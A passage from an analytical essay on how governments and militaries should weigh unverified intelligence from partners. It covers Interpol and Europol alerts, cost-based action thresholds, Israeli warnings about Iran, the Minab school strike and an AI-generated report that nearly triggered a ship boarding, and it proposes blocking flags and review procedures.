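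The lawyers recommend that the commission give very little weight to evidence that a country won't disclose even in summary. Applying this rule to every allied report would mean discarding many true warnings, since intelligence services often have good reasons to protect a source. The rule makes more sense when a claim could send a named person to prison, because that person may be the only one who can show that the claim is false.

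In late 2026, Interpol's assembly made the Silver Notice permanent. The notice helps countries trace assets. Ben Keith, a lawyer who works on such cases, told Tatlow that it is subject to fewer checks than a Red Notice, is harder to remove, and could lead banks to freeze a dissident's accounts.

### Foreign accusations in European databases

The European Union wrote a stricter test into law in 2022. Its police agency, Europol, receives information about suspects from countries outside the EU, but frontline officers often couldn't see it. *Regulation (EU) 2022/1190* lets member states turn this information into "information alerts" in the Schengen Information System (SIS), a database that police and border guards search across much of Europe.

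Europol must first analyse the information and confirm that the source is reliable and that what it says about the person is accurate, asking the supplier questions if necessary. It also searches SIS for an existing alert on the same person. It then proposes an alert to one or more member states and shares the information it holds on the case. A state that receives the proposal does its own verification before deciding whether to enter the alert. If it enters the alert, another member state can have it flagged so that its own officers don't act on it.

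Member states have 12 months to report what they decided about a proposal. Europol reports to them every six months on the alerts they entered and the proposals they turned down. If Europol finds evidence that an alert is factually wrong, it must tell the state that entered it within two working days. According to the regulation's preamble, Europol should act especially if it learns that a foreign government shared the information for political reasons.

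On paper this is a better test than Interpol's, because it covers whether the claim is true. It also adds a check by a second body, the member state, before an alert is issued. That check is less independent than it looks, however, because the member state may have little information beyond what Europol supplies. Europol and the member state may both end up asking the same foreign government to vouch for its own informant.

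The regulation also bars Europol from passing on information "clearly" obtained in obvious violation of human rights. But coercion is seldom clear at the time. Al-Libi's claim, for example, had been circulating for about two years before he told the CIA how he had been treated in Egypt.

The system also lacks Interpol's best source of corrections, complaints, which led to the removal of at least 322 Interpol files in 2024. An officer who finds a person with an information alert discreetly notes their route, companions and belongings, and must not let them learn of the alert. Few people will complain about an alert they have never heard of, so errors will come to light mainly if Europol or a government looks for them. The subtitle of *Europol and the Schengen Information System*, an academic critique, calls Europol's new role a dangerous "unsupervised" extension of powers. No public figures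 seem to show how often member states reject Europol's proposals or how many alerts have proved false.

On 2 December 2026, Interpol's assembly approved a cooperation agreement with the EU. It covers Europol and the EU's border agency, and provides a legal basis for exchanging information with ETIAS, the system that will screen visitors who don't need a visa (INTERPOL, 2026). The agreement includes safeguards for personal data. But a government can send the same accusation to Interpol as a notice and to Europol as intelligence, and it will look like two accusations unless each record identifies the government that made it.

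## Deciding when a claim cannot be verified

A commander often has to decide before any check has settled the claim. If the satellite image is positive, the probability that the warehouse holds missile parts is 78%, and the commander may have to choose without learning anything more. Whether 78% is enough depends on what the commander wants to do and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

### How sure is sure enough

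Suppose that leaving the warehouse alone when it holds missile parts does 100 units of harm, and that striking it when it is empty does 2,000, mostly by killing people who work there. Of 100 buildings with an estimate of 78%, 22 are empty. Striking all of them would do 44,000 units of harm, and leaving them all alone would do 7,800. The two options are equally bad at a probability of:

2,000 / (2,000 + 100) ≈ 95%

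The same calculation works for any action. The threshold is the loss from acting if the claim is false, divided by the sum of that loss and the net benefit of acting if the claim is true. The table compares each action with doing nothing, using invented figures.

| Action | Cost if the claim is false | Net benefit if it is true | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the receiver's patrols out of missile range | 2 | 50 | 4% |
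| Keep a drone over the building for a week | 9 | 51 | 15% |
| Send soldiers to search the building | 400 | 60 | 87% |
| Strike it | 2,000 | 100 | 95% |

The estimate is 10% before any partner has reported, which is enough to justify moving the patrols. A yes from the partner with a stake in the building raises it to 21%, which justifies the drone. A positive satellite check raises it to 78%, which still justifies only more surveillance. If a second partner with no stake in the building then says yes from its own evidence, the estimate reaches about 97%, which is enough for a strike if the only alternative is to do nothing. If soldiers can reach the building, a search is worth about 46 units at 97% and a strike 37, and the strike becomes the better choice only when the estimate passes about 98%.

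One partner's word could almost never justify the strike. Raising the probability that the claim is true from 10% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of about 170. That ratio can be at most 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance that the partner would say yes whether or not the claim was true. The receiver would therefore have to be sure that *q* was below about 0.6%, and no map of the partner's interests is precise enough to establish that.

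The weak point of this method is the figure of 2,000, because a commander who wants to strike at a probability of 78% can get permission by lowering it to 300, which reduces the threshold to 75%. The receiver should therefore agree on harm figures for each type of building and action before a report arrives. A partner can also lower the threshold without changing the evidence, by adding that the missile parts will leave tonight. That makes waiting look more harmful, so the system should record the urgency as a separate claim and discount it for the partner's interest, as it did the first claim.

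The law of war also limits the commander, though it sets no percentage. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that anyone planning an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If in doubt, they must presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is civilian. These rules come from a treaty the United States hasn't joined, but lawyers widely treat them as binding custom. A cost calculation can make a commander more cautious than the law requires, but it can't excuse skipping a feasible check.

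### Israel's warnings to Washington

Since 2025 Israel has repeatedly warned the United States about Iranian plans that American agencies couldn't confirm. The Jerusalem Post's *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Donald Trump*, a Reuters report from August 2026, describes several alleged plots to kill the president, including one with a sniper and one with a knife at a public event. The warnings began shortly before the 12-day war of June 2025 and became more frequent before the United States attacked Iran in February 2026. American agencies had long believed that Iran wanted revenge for the killing of its general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, but the CIA couldn't corroborate some of the specific plots. That motive makes a plot more likely, but Israel's analysts knew of it too, so it does little to confirm any particular report.

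The most detailed warning came before the NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026. Israeli officials told the White House that Iran might try to shoot down President Trump's aircraft, possibly with a shoulder-launched missile. Turkey's agencies had no evidence of this and told the Americans so. American officials secretly moved Trump to a different aircraft for the flight out of Turkey.

Changing aircraft was reasonable even if the warning was probably false, because the disruption was minor compared with losing a president. A probability well below 1% could justify it. Going to war requires far stronger evidence. Yet Reuters had earlier reported that before launching the February campaign, Trump also considered Israeli intelligence about attempts on his life. Nobody outside the government can tell how much that intelligence influenced him.

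A decision-support system should therefore record which actions a claim is strong enough to support. It should also avoid treating a precaution taken because of a claim as evidence for that claim. If the software treated the change of aircraft as a sign that the threat was credible, it would be counting Israel's warning twice.

Israel's embassy denied that the country uses intelligence to steer American policy. The denial proves little, since a partner would issue one whether or not it was true. The embassy's spokesperson argued more persuasively that the same critics would accuse Israel of concealing critical information if it kept quiet. A partner that hears of a plot against an ally's president has to pass it on, however weak the evidence. Critics could fairly object to how Israel described its evidence, but the public record doesn't include the warnings, so outsiders can't check this.

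A second dispute began in the autumn. Ynet's *Israel warns US that Iran may use chemical weapons against regional adversaries* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the warning alarmed some American officials and made others suspect that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to draw Trump back into the war. Netanyahu had no clear path to forming a government after a recent election, and some analysts thought an emergency might help him. Israel gave Gulf governments its conclusions but, according to a regional official, no supporting evidence.

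The next day, *Iran has no chemical capability threatening Israel, defense official says* (Yehoshua, 2026) reported a senior Israeli defence official as saying that Iran had no such capability "at this point". The statement is more credible because it went against the government's own case, although the official may have been reassuring the Israeli public only about the threat to Israel. Israel's civil defence command had also made no unusual preparations for a chemical attack. This is weaker evidence, because the warning concerned Iran's regional adversaries generally and a government may avoid alarming its own people.

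In mid-November Netanyahu sent Roman Gofman, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to Washington with more intelligence. Raw Story's *Trump's own officials raise red flag over ally's intel* (2026) summarises what American newspapers reported. Netanyahu wanted the United States to join four to seven days of air strikes, and some officials called the intelligence "driven by an agenda". But American agencies had their own evidence that Iran was stepping up its work on chemical and biological weapons. Their prevailing view was that Iran wanted to deter large attacks and wouldn't use the weapons first. By 19 November Trump was again considering another offensive, a week after calling one "quite unlikely".

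Much of the quarrel goes away if the warning is split into separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Iran is expanding its chemical weapons work | Israeli intelligence; American evidence of greater efforts; a 2024 American assessment that research was probably continuing | Little in public |
| Iran could soon carry out an attack | Israeli intelligence about missiles and smuggling | The Israeli defence official's statement; the difficulty of dispersing an agent from a missile |
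| Iran would use the weapons first | Israeli intelligence | The prevailing American view |

The American evidence supports the first claim, but the argument for urgent air strikes depends mostly on the other two. Software that stored the whole warning as one item marked "partly corroborated" would make the third claim look better supported than it is. In the meantime, the United States and the Gulf states could stockpile antidotes and search suspicious cargo, which would be worth doing even if the warning is unlikely to be true.

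The Gulf governments' doubts also deserve some skepticism, because the war had made them targets and they preferred economic pressure. But they had much to lose from a chemical attack. If one of them had confirmed the warning from its own sources, that would have been strong evidence, because it would have gone against the policy it wanted.

### Warnings that people could ignore

A threshold is useful only if something stops people from acting on claims that fall below it. Two American failures in the Iran war show how such safeguards break down. Neither involved deception by an ally, so applying them to partner feeds is an inference, but allied claims would pass through the same kind of system.

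The school at Minab that was struck on 28 February 2026 occupied a building that had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, but ten years later the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still described the building as military. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and flagged it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. In 2002, the notice warning that an Iraqi major had fabricated information failed in the same way.

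Three sources told CNN that the target-development system also issued alerts that old intelligence needed rechecking, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams, relaying the same investigation, adds that the officers didn't want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon hasn't published its findings. Vetting, a further check of the intelligence behind a target, was optional, and it isn't clear whether anyone did it.

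Accounts disagree about how far AI contributed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames analysts who missed changes in the satellite pictures. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review cited overreliance on AI along with old data and staff cuts. These accounts can all be partly right. People left the wrong label in the database, and software that passed it on quickly would have given them less time to notice the error.

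Such mistakes also predate the software. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 American strike that killed 10 civilians.

In the second case, AI did produce the error. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that during the war an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked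 the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", although CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying.

The report's familiar format apparently made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence. A partner's guess could gain authority the same way. If a language model turned the dock worker's hearsay into a standard report, the format would give an officer no reason to ask who had looked inside the crates.

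The officials who saved the situation did so by opening the original material after the launch. Launching before the check is finished is acceptable if everyone knows which step can't be undone. Aircraft can turn back, so a commander may launch them while analysts are still checking, but the boarding has to wait for the result. This is still risky, because people who have launched aircraft will be reluctant to call them back.

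### Flags that block

At Minab, by CNN's account, the system warned people and they carried on. A blocking flag would stop the target from moving to the next stage until someone resolved the problem or took responsibility for overriding it. For partner feeds, four conditions seem serious enough to block an irreversible action:

- the estimate is below the threshold for that action;
- the estimate falls below the threshold when the software leaves out one partner, or a group of partners that gain from the same decision;
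- the information is older than the limit for that type of target, or its date is missing;
- a language model wrote or summarised the report and nobody has compared it with the original.

The second condition is that no irreversible action may rest on one partner's word. If only one ally has access and is telling the truth, the receiver can still move its patrols, watch the building and warn civilians, but it may lose the chance to destroy the missiles. Soldiers under fire, as near Galkayo, can't wait for a second source, so the rule should cover planned operations and leave immediate self-defence to the commander on the spot.

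A country that decides when a war begins can check old target records before the first day, which reduces the delay officers will complain about when targets are blocked. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If 300 of those had old records and each took an analyst an hour to check, 30 analysts would need ten hours. Some of the checking can also be automated. Targeting experts have suggested comparing each target with public services such as Google Maps, and the Minab school had been visible online for years.

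If the system blocks too many targets, staff will find that nearly every flagged target is fine and start overriding flags without reading them. The operator should track how often staff override each type of flag and how often those overrides prove wrong. If a type of flag rarely finds a real problem, the operator should narrow it so that staff keep reading the others.

A named person should be able to override a block, because the flag will sometimes be wrong. That person shouldn't be the officer who has to deliver the target list. They should decide on one target at a time, because if one click can release 300 targets, the block is only a warning. The record should include the name, the reason, the time and the estimate with and without each partner. Just Security's analysis suggests the name also matters legally, because under American military law prosecutors can charge neglect of duty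 without proving intent but have to tie the neglect to a particular person.

Even a named person may approve too quickly. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer with four minutes per target has time to read an estimate but not to question it. The commander therefore has to limit how many approvals each officer gives per hour, even if that means fewer strikes. These rules would partly restore older practice. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), American forces had come to rely on several intelligence sources, advisers on the civilian surroundings, and confirmation of a lawful target before approval.

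### Reviewing the decision afterwards

The US military already has a three-stage process for reviewing its strikes. The first two stages assess whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target, and the third examines all the relevant intelligence. According to Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), which carries CNN's reporting, the military finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike but hadn't ordered the third by early July. One American official said a separate, independent investigation had replaced it. CNN's sources said the military could have done both. They also said US Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned, while other commanders were still choosing targets.

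Reviewers of a strike based on a partner's claim should finish by updating that partner's record on the subject. If there was an error, they first have to work out who made it. If the partner reported crates and the receiver's language model changed "crates" to "missile parts", the error shouldn't count against the partner.

The review should also cover claims on which the receiver didn't act, or acted only cautiously. Nobody fired at the president's aircraft in Turkey, but this is only weak evidence that Israel was wrong. If a real plot would have come to light 20% of the time, hearing nothing more has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which lowers a 5% estimate that the plot was real only to about 4%. A partner that sends many such warnings will have many unresolved cases, and a receiver that counted them all as false would punish it for events that precautions may have prevented.

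### Confronting a partner

When a review or an audit suggests that a partner's reports are distorted, the receiver needs to work out whether the partner made an honest error, was deceived by an informant, or was itself deceptive. The partner will deny an accusation in all three cases. It is more useful to ask for something specific, such as the original interview notes or an explanation of why the photographs show no guards. The partner's service may then discover that its informant lied and join the receiver's investigation. The receiver should say what it believes is false without revealing which sensor or source contradicted the claim, or the partner will learn what to avoid next time.

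Software should find everything derived from the doubtful report and block any irreversible action that depends on it. It can do this the same day, before anyone has decided who was at fault.

The receiver should also make correcting a report less damaging to a partner than hiding the problem. If a partner learns that its informant invented a story and keeps quiet, it might face a 20% chance that the receiver will discover the truth and impose a penalty of 10 units. Its expected loss is then 2 units, so it has a reason to speak up only if it would lose less than that by admitting the error. In 2002, Germany's intelligence service was certain to be embarrassed if it officially admitted its doubts about Curveball, and perhaps had little to lose if it didn't. A receiver could promise in advance that a report the partner withdraws within a set time won't count against the partner's record, while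 a false report that the receiver discovers will.

If the evidence points to deliberate deception, the receiver should limit its response to the subject where the deception happened. It can raise *q* for claims about the partner's rival and keep those claims out of the targeting system until an analyst has read them. It can offer to relax these measures in return for something a deceiver would be reluctant to give, such as a meeting with the informant or a random sample of the photographs. Ending the whole exchange makes sense only if the partner has deceived the receiver on several subjects, or if its remaining reports aren't worth checking.

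### What distrust costs

Suppose the receiver can stop and search lorries leaving suspect warehouses. Each needless search costs 40 units and each useful one gains 60, so searching is worthwhile above 40%. An honest partner's yes raises the estimate to 47%, which is enough. If the receiver wrongly believes that the partner has a 30% chance of saying yes regardless, it will put the estimate at 21% and let the lorries go. Over 1,000 warehouses, the partner says yes to 170, and 80 of them hold parts. The receiver gives up:

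80 × 60 − 90 × 40 = 1,200 units

If the partner is that biased and the receiver trusts it anyway, the receiver will carry out 333 needless searches and 86 useful ones, for a loss of 8,160. This is about seven times the loss from wrongly distrusting the partner, so the receiver should stop the searches once the chance that the partner is this biased passes about 13%. When protective measures involve little loss, the receiver should act even on claims from partners it distrusts.

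These sums leave out how the partner reacts. A partner that sees its true reports make no difference has less reason to spend money collecting them or to risk an informant's life. It may also withhold the next warning, or share less of the detail needed to check it. In 2022, governments that discounted accurate warnings about Ukraine lost time to prepare. In November 2026, an American official who dismissed all of Israel's reports on Iran's chemical weapons because Netanyahu wanted air strikes would have dismissed the part that American agencies had evidence for.
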